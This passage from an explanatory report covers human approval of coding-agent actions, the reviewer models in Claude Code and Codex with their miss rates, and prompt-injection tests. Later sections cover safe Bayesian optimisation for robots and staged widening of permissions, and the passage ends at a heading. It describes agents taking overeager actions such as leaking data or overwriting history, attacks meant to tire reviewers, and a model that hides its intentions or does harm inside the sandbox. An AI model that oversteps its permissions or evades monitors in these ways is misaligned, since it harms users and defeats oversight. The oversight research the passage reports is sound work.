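A third group in Yan's study set rules beforehand for four kinds of consequence, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the excessive actions still went through, nearly all with their approval. Reducing the number of prompts does not by itself make people more careful.

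### Who reads the prompts

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions before approving them. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code can't always make up for this, because a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

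Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did.

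These figures are self-reported, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The comparison between code review and action approval is harder to dismiss, because the same people answered both questions.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

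Permission prompts often don't help users pick out the safe actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

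Even a reviewer who reads well has limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because a malicious action arrives when the person is no longer reading. By a rough calculation from the figures for Anthropic's testers, if people catch 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% after 50 prompts, the gate that sends fewer actions stops more of them as long as it forwards at least 30% of the dangerous commands. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

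*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, watching for low-quality approvals, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve. An individual programmer can't do much of this, because the person who wants the bug fixed is usually the one who answers the agent's approval prompts.

Careless approvals do further harm if an agent learns from them. An agent that generalises as in Plaut and colleagues' model would apply one careless "yes" to every similar situation. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, and that they distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach, since the agent can't tell from a bare "no" which the user meant.

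### How reviewer models work

Claude Code and Codex can both send an action to a reviewer model instead of a person. The two reviewers work with different information:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What does the reviewer receive? | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their results |
| When do denials stop the agent? | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

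Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, adding those messages and the results of actions made the reviewer worse at catching overeager behaviour. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

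Hiding information from the reviewer can make an action harder to judge. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Codex's reviewer can often tell, because it receives results and can look things up without changing anything, but this also exposes it to any hostile text in those results.

Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a single yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the first stage would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on one set of real cases.

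After a denial, the agent continues the task. It receives the reason and is told to find a safer way, not to work around the block, so wrongly blocking a safe action usually leads to one retry. After too many denials, Claude Code asks the user, or stops the process if it is running from a script with no user to ask. Codex interrupts the turn. A Codex user can override a particular denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse.

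Agents that give work to other agents create a further problem. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorised. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for. The reviewer checks the subagent's actions again before the results go back to the main agent.

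### Why the error rates are not comparable

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions that Claude attempted in employees' real sessions. An employee had denied each one at the time, or someone had flagged it later. The reviewer let about nine through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted something that looked like the user's approval without checking whether it covered the full effect of the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't approved overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

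OpenAI reports a lower miss rate than Anthropic, but on very different test cases. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work and entered the set only if somebody noticed them. OpenAI's team made up its cases to cover data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Made-up cases may state the user's wishes more clearly than real conversations do, and Anthropic's reviewer had the most trouble when consent was unclear.

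Changing the test cases moved each company's results by about as much as the gap between the two companies. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Codex's reviewer caught 99.3% of the attacks in three categories of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads), but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The OpenAI team says most of the additional misses were not serious.

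OpenAI also published a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer therefore cut the number of interruptions a person would have faced from 720 to three. The snapshot doesn't include a count of harmful actions among the 713 approvals or the 9,280 unreviewed actions, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

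The effect of a miss rate also depends on how often dangerous actions occur. Suppose ten of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of them and let about two through. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, so most of its denials would be mistakes. A person who caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions would let about nine through.

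### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI systems for safety, checked Anthropic's reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer against some of the attacks, and the miss rate across those and a second set that Anthropic never saw fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these aren't the miss rates for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

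Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Nearly all of Claude's resistance came from the agent rather than the reviewer, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against recent Claude models with no permission checks. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, so the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

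Results are much worse in tests where the harm is hidden inside a tool. *Shall We Approve?* uses the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the files left by earlier builds and compiles the program again. Each project's build file defines what "clean" does, so the command deletes only those leftover files in one folder but also deletes the source code in another. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell whether it will delete the source code.

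The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Six existing approval systems, including Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers' own system, which tries each command in a sandbox first, allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones.

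The test targets the weakness that the system fixes, so existing reviewers should do better on ordinary commands than on this test. The method works only for effects that someone can roll back. It disconnects the sandbox from the network, so it can show a reviewer which files a build would delete, but not what would happen if the agent published a release.

### High-stakes actions

Neither company says its reviewer is good enough for everything. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. When it introduced auto mode, it said that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode was a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who read every command carefully.

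Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving commands. They also say it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could send a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

Anthropic's advice doesn't necessarily conflict with its own study, in which people missed most of the dangerous commands. The testers answered a stream of routine prompts in a system that wasn't theirs, and production changes don't have to be reviewed that way. In its documentation, OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to cover their common safe work, which leaves fewer requests to judge. A company could also be selective about who reviews each request. For a database migration, it could ask the engineer responsible for the database instead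 of whoever is running the agent, and show that engineer which tables the migration dropped in a test copy.

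## How can a robot widen its safe region by measuring?

A robot can sometimes do without an approval gate, where somebody has to judge each new action, because a sensor can often measure its safety constraint. The robot tries an action from its safe set and measures the remaining safety margin. It then uses that margin to work out which untried actions are also safe.

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Berkenkamp and colleagues adapted it for robots by letting designers set several safety constraints separate from the performance they want to improve.

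### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt begins with a starting region S₀ that somebody else has to supply. It then repeats these steps:

1. It fits a *Gaussian process* to the measurements so far. For every action, this statistical model gives a best estimate μ(a) of the safety score g(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which is small near actions the robot has tried and larger further away.
2. It calculates a lower bound l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a) and an upper bound u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a). A larger β makes the bounds more cautious.
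3. It adds an untried action a′ to the trusted region if some trusted action a satisfies l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0. Here ‖a − a′‖ is the distance between the two actions, and L is the limit described earlier on how fast g can change. If there are several constraints, a′ has to pass this test for all of them.
4. It looks within the trusted region for *expanders* and *maximisers*. An expander is an action that would bring new actions into the region if its score turned out to equal its upper bound. A maximiser is an action that might perform better than the best performance already assured. From these candidates, SafeOpt picks the action with the most uncertain result.
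5. The robot carries out that action and measures its performance and every safety score.

Step 4 balances widening the region against improving performance without a preset schedule. Early on, the most uncertain actions usually lie at the edge of the region, so SafeOpt mostly widens it. As the scores approach the safety limit, SafeOpt starts switching between the two goals. It only tries actions that could widen the region or turn out to be the best.

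### An example with speed

Suppose a warehouse robot turns a corner beside a shelf, and g(v) is the smallest gap, in metres, between the robot and the shelf at speed v. The robot swings wider at higher speeds. Its designers believe that each extra metre per second reduces the gap by at most one metre, so L = 1.

After some runs at 0.2 m/s, the model estimates the gap at 0.4 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If β is 2, the lower bound is 0.3 m. The robot can afford to lose that much clearance, so SafeOpt trusts every speed up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 m/s. The next trials might go like this:

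| Speed tried | Lower bound on the gap | Highest speed then trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.70 m/s |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.75 m/s |

The steps get shorter as the gap closes, so the robot can approach the limit without crossing it. The robot can also widen the safe region without speeding up. If more runs at 0.2 m/s give the same estimate but halve the standard deviation, the lower bound rises to 0.35 m and SafeOpt classifies speeds up to 0.55 m/s as safe.

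These speeds are safe only if L is large enough. If the gap can actually shrink by two metres for each extra metre per second, the first step should have stopped at 0.2 + 0.3/2 = 0.35 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the robot could lose 0.6 m of clearance when it can be sure of only 0.3 m, so it might hit the shelf.

Runs at 0.2 m/s can't reveal this mistake, because measurements at a single speed contain no information about the slope. A run at 0.25 m/s might have given some warning, but SafeOpt tends to go straight to the edge of the trusted region, where a wrong L is most dangerous. Setting L far too high is safe but slow. With L = 10, the first step would raise the speed by only 0.03 m/s.

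### The safety theorem

Suppose the true score is never below the lower bound. If a is a trusted action and a′ passes the test in step 3, then

g(a′) ≥ g(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0,

so a′ is safe. Every action in S₀ is safe by assumption, so the region stays safe each time it grows. The difficulty is choosing β so that the bounds hold for every action in every round. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that SafeOpt can do this under the following conditions:

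- S₀ contains at least one action, and all its actions are safe.
- There is a finite list of possible actions.
- L is a valid limit on how fast the scores and the performance can change.
- The noise in each measurement averages zero and is rarely much larger than a known scale s.
- The functions for performance and safety have a *norm* of at most B. The norm is a single number for how large and how irregular a function is, judged by the model's own idea of smoothness.
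- β is B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, however many there are. After enough trials, SafeOpt also finds a setting whose performance is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best it could safely reach from S₀. The number of trials in the theorem grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance at least quadruples that number.

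### What the quadrotor flights add

For their flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues simplified the algorithm. They left out L, which they considered hard to choose, and treated any setting whose own lower bound met the constraint as safe. They prove that this version is still safe if β is large enough, but they no longer have a proof that it explores everything it can safely reach. In the flights, however, they set β to 2 instead of using the formula.

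*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) first reported the thirty trials with two gains. The algorithm chose among 10,000 pairs of gains. The researchers set the safety limit somewhat below the starting controller's performance because, without this initial margin, the algorithm could never have trusted a neighbouring pair. A starting region must therefore be safe by some margin.

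The first three trials stayed close to the starting pair. Later trials spread more widely, and the last ones concentrated around the best gains. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safety rule, would have started by setting both gains to 0.1, which would have made the drone unstable.

The later experiment limited rotation to 0.5 radians per second, which left the algorithm little margin. The drone could hardly make its one-metre move while rotating at less than 0.4 radians per second, so the safety score was usually below 0.1. The algorithm still improved the flight, mainly by increasing the damping.

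To fly the circle faster, the researchers added speed to the model as a *context*, meaning a condition that the algorithm doesn't choose. They used data from flights at 1 m/s to predict which settings would be safe at slightly higher speeds. They then flew at the highest speed for which the model had a safe setting, and repeated this until they reached 1.8 m/s. The theorem covers a change of context only if the new context has at least one setting already known to be safe. If it has none, the researchers suggest stopping to ask an expert.

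As with the knot-tying robot, thirty trials without a violation are fairly weak evidence of safety, since a method that broke the limit in 5% of trials would still have about a 21% chance of completing all thirty without a violation.

### Rules of thumb in place of proven bounds

Fixing β at 2 was common practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proven bounds with a rule of thumb. This removes the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested whether it also causes failures. They generated a random smooth function with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each way of setting β:

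| How the researchers set β | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, with the norm wrongly given as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Proven formula, with the correct norm | 0 |

The formula was meant to keep failures below 1%, or about 100 runs, and it did when given the correct norm. Because the formula adds the norm to another positive term, its bounds extended more than ten standard deviations on each side, compared with two under the rule of thumb.

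Testing a single artificial function can't establish a failure rate for real robots. The researchers set the safety threshold only slightly below the function's average, so a large share of the settings were probably unsafe. In a related test with 100 random functions, bounds with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function in about 27% of data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the bounds must have been nearly always right for some functions and usually wrong for others. This variation would explain why the rule of thumb has often worked on real machines. But engineers can't tune β by trial and error on a machine that must never fail, because they would already need a safe β to run the trials.

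The proven formula has a problem too, because it requires an upper limit on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive one reliably from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how quickly a robot loses clearance as it speeds up, but not the norm of the clearance function. Guessing a limit that is too low can make violations common, as in the middle row of the table, while guessing one that is far too high may make the bounds so wide that the safe region never grows.

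### Relying only on the slope

The remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization* (LoSBO), doesn't use the statistical model to decide what is safe. If y is a measured safety score and the measurement error is never larger than E, the true score is at least y − E. LoSBO therefore trusts a′ when

y − E − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0.

The robot still uses the model to choose which trusted action to try next, so a poor model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. If L and E are correct, the trials are certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be.

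Suppose the warehouse robot measures a gap of 0.4 m at 0.2 m/s, and its sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1 m. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO then treats speeds up to 0.5 m/s as safe. It makes the same mistake as SafeOpt if the true slope can reach 2.

LoSBO therefore depends on somebody knowing valid limits for L and E. The researchers suggest getting L from physics or a highly accurate simulator. Estimating it from trials on the machine would be circular, because those trials would already have to be safe. A limit on error can be hard to justify too, since a rare gust of wind may disturb a drone more than anything in its test flights. LoSBO did well in simulations, but there is no proof that it explores everything it safely could.

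Even so, LoSBO makes the assumptions easier to check. A colleague can challenge the claim that a robot loses at most one metre of clearance for each metre per second of speed, but would have little basis for challenging a norm of 10. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) worked with engineers from the car-parts company ZF to apply the approach to vehicles in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*.

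Measurements can also go out of date. Safe Bayesian optimisation normally assumes that an action's true score stays the same, but wear and changes in operation can alter it (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023). Their paper, *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, presents a method that returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again when new measurements disagree with the model.

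### Safe settings beyond an unsafe band

SafeOpt can miss good actions even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose an engineer is tuning the stiffness of a robot arm on a scale from 0 to 10. Settings below 4 are safe, and settings between 4 and 6 make the arm shake violently. Above 6 the arm is safe again and much more accurate. If SafeOpt starts at 2, it will never try 7.

To see why, let a be a trusted setting below the band, b an unsafe setting inside it and a′ a safe setting above it. Since g(b) is negative and g changes by at most L per unit, g(a) must be less than L|a − b|. That is less than L|a − a′|, the margin SafeOpt needs at a before trusting a′. More trials below the band can't help, because the true margin there is too small. If the arm has a second setting, such as damping, there may be a safe route around the band.

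Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) developed GoSafe to reach separate safe areas. SafeOpt has to be confident that a trial will be safe from beginning to end, whereas GoSafe can interrupt the trial. It works roughly as follows:

1. It explores near the starting region in the same way as SafeOpt, and learns from which states of the robot a trusted controller can take over safely.
2. It tries a distant setting and monitors the robot's state throughout the trial.
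3. If the robot is about to leave the states from which a trusted controller can recover, that controller takes over.
4. If the trial finishes without a takeover, the new setting joins the trusted region, and GoSafe explores around it.

For the robot arm, GoSafe could try a stiffness of 7 directly. If the arm began to shake, the controller with a stiffness of 2 would take over.

This is the same idea as the backup controller in the Simplex architecture, except that GoSafe learns where the backup works instead of having engineers calculate it from a model. Searching for those states becomes difficult when it takes many numbers to describe the robot. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) made the approach practical for more complex machines, such as robot arms, by reusing states the robot had already visited during safe trials.

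Both methods work only if the danger develops slowly enough for the backup to act. They would help with an arm that gradually starts to shake, but not with a setting that snaps a cable in the first millisecond.

### How large the starting region must be

Another way to reach a separate safe area is to begin with a larger and more varied starting region. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) analyses a method that first tries random actions from the starting region. The method uses the results to estimate the whole safety function, then chooses the most promising action that the estimate shows to be safe. It doesn't need L, and it can jump across an unsafe band.

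For this to work, the starting region must contain enough different actions to determine the function everywhere. How many that takes depends on the type of function and the number of settings. These figures follow from the paper's formulas:

| Assumed safety function | Different safe actions needed with 2 settings | With 7 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with no constant term | 2 | 7 |
| Quadratic | 6 | 36 |
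| Cubic | 10 | 120 |
| Any function of a common, very smooth type | About 160 | Hundreds of millions |

The last row is only a rough guide, because it leaves out constant factors and assumes 500 trials and a tolerance of 0.01. It still shows that the method is realistic only for simple constraints or very few settings.

SafeOpt can start from a single safe action, but it may never find the best action. In simulations by Amani and colleagues, their method did poorly when it started from a small safe region. When the starting region was large enough, their method beat the SafeOpt-type methods, which couldn't reach the best action. Designers who know only one safe setting and have no backup controller therefore have little choice but to expand from that setting gradually.

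### Accepting some failures

SafeOpt also becomes impractical when a robot has many settings. The quadrotor's 10,000 pairs come from 100 values for each of two gains. At the same resolution, seven gains would have 100 trillion combinations. Some newer methods, including a variant of LoSBO, don't need a grid of combinations, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) continues work on this problem. But even without a grid, one measurement provides evidence of safety for only a tiny part of a space with many dimensions.

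In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that SafeOpt couldn't expand its safe region at all in a test with 1,000 settings. Their method, HdSafeBO, accepts a chosen probability that each trial will be unsafe. It compresses the settings into fewer dimensions and searches near the best safe result so far. It may try an action if the *upper* bound on the action's safety score is at least zero, which allows actions whose safety is uncertain.

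HdSafeBO had a higher share of safe trials than the other methods in that test, but its guarantee is weak. The guarantee holds with the upper bound only if designers require each trial to be safe with a probability below one half. If the bound lies one standard deviation above the estimate, the guaranteed chance of safety is 16%. To guarantee more than one half, the method has to go back to the lower bound.

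Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a crash sometimes means only a failed experiment. A few crashes may then be acceptable, because bolder trials can lead to better settings. This could apply to a drone that flies into a net, but not to one flying above people.

Failures can also show the robot where the boundary is. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) simulated a simple hovering craft whose controller could lead it into a failure state. The learning algorithm started with a cautious estimate of which actions were safe in each state. It let the controller act normally unless the estimate ruled out the controller's action. The craft failed four times in 20 runs, the last time in run 15.

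By the end, the estimate still left out 43% of the combinations of state and action that were actually safe. Yet the craft's actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the available range on average, because the controller would not have taken most of the excluded safe actions anyway. The algorithm only needed to rule out the unsafe actions that the controller would otherwise have chosen. When the researchers replaced the controller with one that acted at random, nearly the whole boundary of the safe region mattered, and the algorithm learned almost all of it.

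A constraint learned this way suits a particular controller. If engineers later install a different one, it may choose unsafe actions that the algorithm never learned to exclude because the old controller never attempted them.

### Why commands have no such distance

To use SafeOpt's extension rule, a coding agent would need a measure of distance between commands and a reliable limit on how much the harm can change over that distance. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have established either for agents built on language models. Work on safe Bayesian optimisation still deals mainly with numerical settings.

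Software can turn commands into lists of numbers, so that commands with similar meanings end up close together. But commands with similar meanings can have very different consequences. "Delete the test database" and "delete the live database" would be close together, although one is routine and the other could be a disaster. If the distance between them is 0.05 and the safety score falls from 1 to −1, L must be at least 40. Even from a command with the best possible score of 1, the agent could then infer only that commands within 0.025 of it are safe, and hardly any useful command would be that close.

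A useful measure would also have to compare the situations in which commands run, because two identical delete commands would otherwise be at distance zero even when one is harmless and the other is not. The privilege labels described earlier, such as "cost 9/10", rank tools by power, but they don't limit how much more harm a tool rated 5 can do than one rated 4.

Researchers have extended the idea from single actions to whole policies. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods which keep an explicit list of safe policies work only for simple controllers with few settings. In the theoretical version of its own method, two policies are close if they choose similar actions in the states the robot visits. The method still needs a first set of safe policies, which could come from a simulator or demonstrations.

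Its distance grows very quickly over long tasks. In a 100-step task where each step can have a safety cost between 0 and 1, the rule adds no more than 1 to the estimated total cost only if the two policies' choices at each step shift the next state by no more than about one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation of the random noise. A practical version uses a learned model of the environment instead. In tests, it had far fewer violations than other methods, but it still had some. Both versions require actions to be numbers, so neither supplies the missing distance between commands.

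Some of a coding agent's choices are numerical, such as how many customers receive an update or how many database rows a command may change. If the agent sends an update to 1% of customers and measures the error rate, it has some evidence about what would happen at 2%. But that evidence may not apply at 50%, where the servers could run out of capacity, so someone has to decide how large an increase one good result justifies.

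## When is a record of safe operation enough to grant more permission?

Designers who widen an agent's permissions in stages have to decide each time how much more a good record justifies. A company might let a coding agent change test databases for a month, then minor live ones, and only later the database that holds customer payments. The agent usually has to work for a period without incidents before it moves to the next *permission stage*. A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems if people had little reason to trust the agent beforehand, or if the next stage involves different work.

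### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of causing harm on every action, independently of its other actions. Its chance of completing n actions without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p. After 300 harmless actions, the bound is 1%. An agent that causes harm on 1% of its actions would still produce such a record about one time in twenty, and would then cause harm about 100 times in its next 10,000 actions.

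*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the record. This does not mean the system has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents, of which 990 cause harm on 1% of their actions and ten never do. After 300 actions each, about 49 of the harmful agents and all ten safe ones have clean records, so roughly five out of six clean records belong to harmful agents.

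It takes a very long record to show that a harm is rare. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour (Strigini, 2021). A coding agent would need three million actions without a catastrophic deletion to show, with the same confidence, that it causes one less than once in a million actions. At 500 actions a day, that would take more than 16 years.

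A large fleet can cover such distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But the public bears the risk while a company builds such a record, so the record comes too late to justify the early stages.

### Combining the record with earlier confidence

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, offer a way to plan the early stages of operation. Some initial confidence justifies a small amount of operation. If that goes well, confidence rises and justifies more operation. They call this *confidence bootstrapping*. They calculate the chance that the next stage will pass without any failure, rather than estimating a failure rate.

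Let θ be the confidence, before the system has operated at all, that it has no dangerous flaw and will never fail. If it does have a flaw, it fails on each action with some unknown probability q. After n clean actions, the chance that the next m actions will also be clean is at least the minimum, over all values of q, of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

Taking the minimum avoids having to guess q. The worst q is low enough that a flawed system has a fair chance of completing the record without failing, but high enough that it may well fail soon afterwards. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the record and the next stage are each 1,000 actions long. The worst q is then about 1 in 1,400. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 never fail. Of the 100 flawed ones, about 49 complete the first 1,000 actions without failing, and about 24 of those also complete the next 1,000. So 924 of the 949 systems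 with clean records, or 97.4%, get through the next stage without failing.

The same formula gives these figures for other stages when θ is 0.9:

| Length of the next stage | Chance of no failure is at least |
|---|---|
| Any length, with no record yet | 90.0% |
| Equal to the record | 97.4% |
| Five times the record | 94.0% |
| Ten times the record | 92.7% |

Bishop and colleagues give the same 94% for a stage five times as long as the record. As the next stage gets longer, the guarantee falls toward the 90% confidence that people started with. If θ is zero, the formula guarantees nothing, however long the record is, so a record can only add to confidence people already had.

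Prior confidence that a system is safe can also shorten the record needed to support a given claim. If we are already 90% confident that a driverless car is a hundred times safer than the target of about one death per 100 million miles, the required record falls from 275 million miles to 69 million.

### Where the first confidence comes from

Nobody can measure θ directly. Bishop and colleagues consider a high value plausible for a simple, thoroughly checked safety system in a controlled place, such as one that brakes a mining truck when a fixed obstacle gets too close. They don't find it plausible that a car's main driving software, which relies on machine learning, never fails. For that software, they propose using confidence that the failure rate is below a very low limit. This gives nearly the same results as long as failures at that rate would add little risk over the period in question.

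The same distinction applies to a coding agent. A team may have good reason to be 90% confident that a database login without delete rights can't delete anything, but much less reason to be equally confident that the language model will never issue a delete command. Bootstrapping therefore works better for permissions that an enforced limit also protects.

Even careful engineers have been badly wrong about θ. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as further examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

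A talk on the Safe Autonomy blog argues that relying on mishap-free testing exposes road users to undue risk, even with a prior belief that the vehicle is "probably perfect", and that phased deployments have the same problem. It instead proposes basing each expansion on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence for why the vehicle is safe.

The objection is strongest at the beginning. With θ at 0.9 and no record, the formula allows up to a 10% chance of an accident, and pedestrians haven't agreed to that risk. Bishop and colleagues' method calculates the risk, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable. The two approaches can work together, since a better safety case would justify a higher θ.

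### How fast the stages can grow

Before choosing the size of the next stage, a team can work out how much prior confidence that stage would require. Bishop and colleagues calculated these values of θ:

| Next stage, as a multiple of the record | θ for a 90% chance of no failure | θ for 95% | θ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
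| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A team that thinks its agent is as likely to be flawed as not can still have 95% confidence in a next stage one-fifth as long as the record. At that pace, the record would double in four stages. Small stages limit the risk in each stage but not the total risk, because a flawed agent will eventually fail if it keeps working. But they give the team time to look for any flaw in other ways, such as further tests.

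Bishop and colleagues also work through the example of a test fleet of driverless cars. Someone is 80% confident that the cars cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. Each stage can then be up to three times as long as the record so far. The company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If nothing goes wrong, it has 13 car-months of experience, which allows another 39. The nine cars would take a little over four months to drive those.

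The calculation is based on how much the agent is used, so elapsed time can be misleading. Suppose one copy of a coding agent works for ten weeks without incident, and the team is willing to allow another 50 agent-weeks of work, five times as much. If the company then gives a copy to each of 50 programmers, they will use up the allowance in one week.

Growing car production also shortens the future period that a safe record can support. If the fleet stays the same size, one year of safe operation can support confidence in five more years, but if the fleet grows at a steady rate, it supports confidence in only about another year and five months. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company quadruples its production rate after five years, and the period it can be confident about immediately drops from 7.2 years to 4.5.

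### After the first failure

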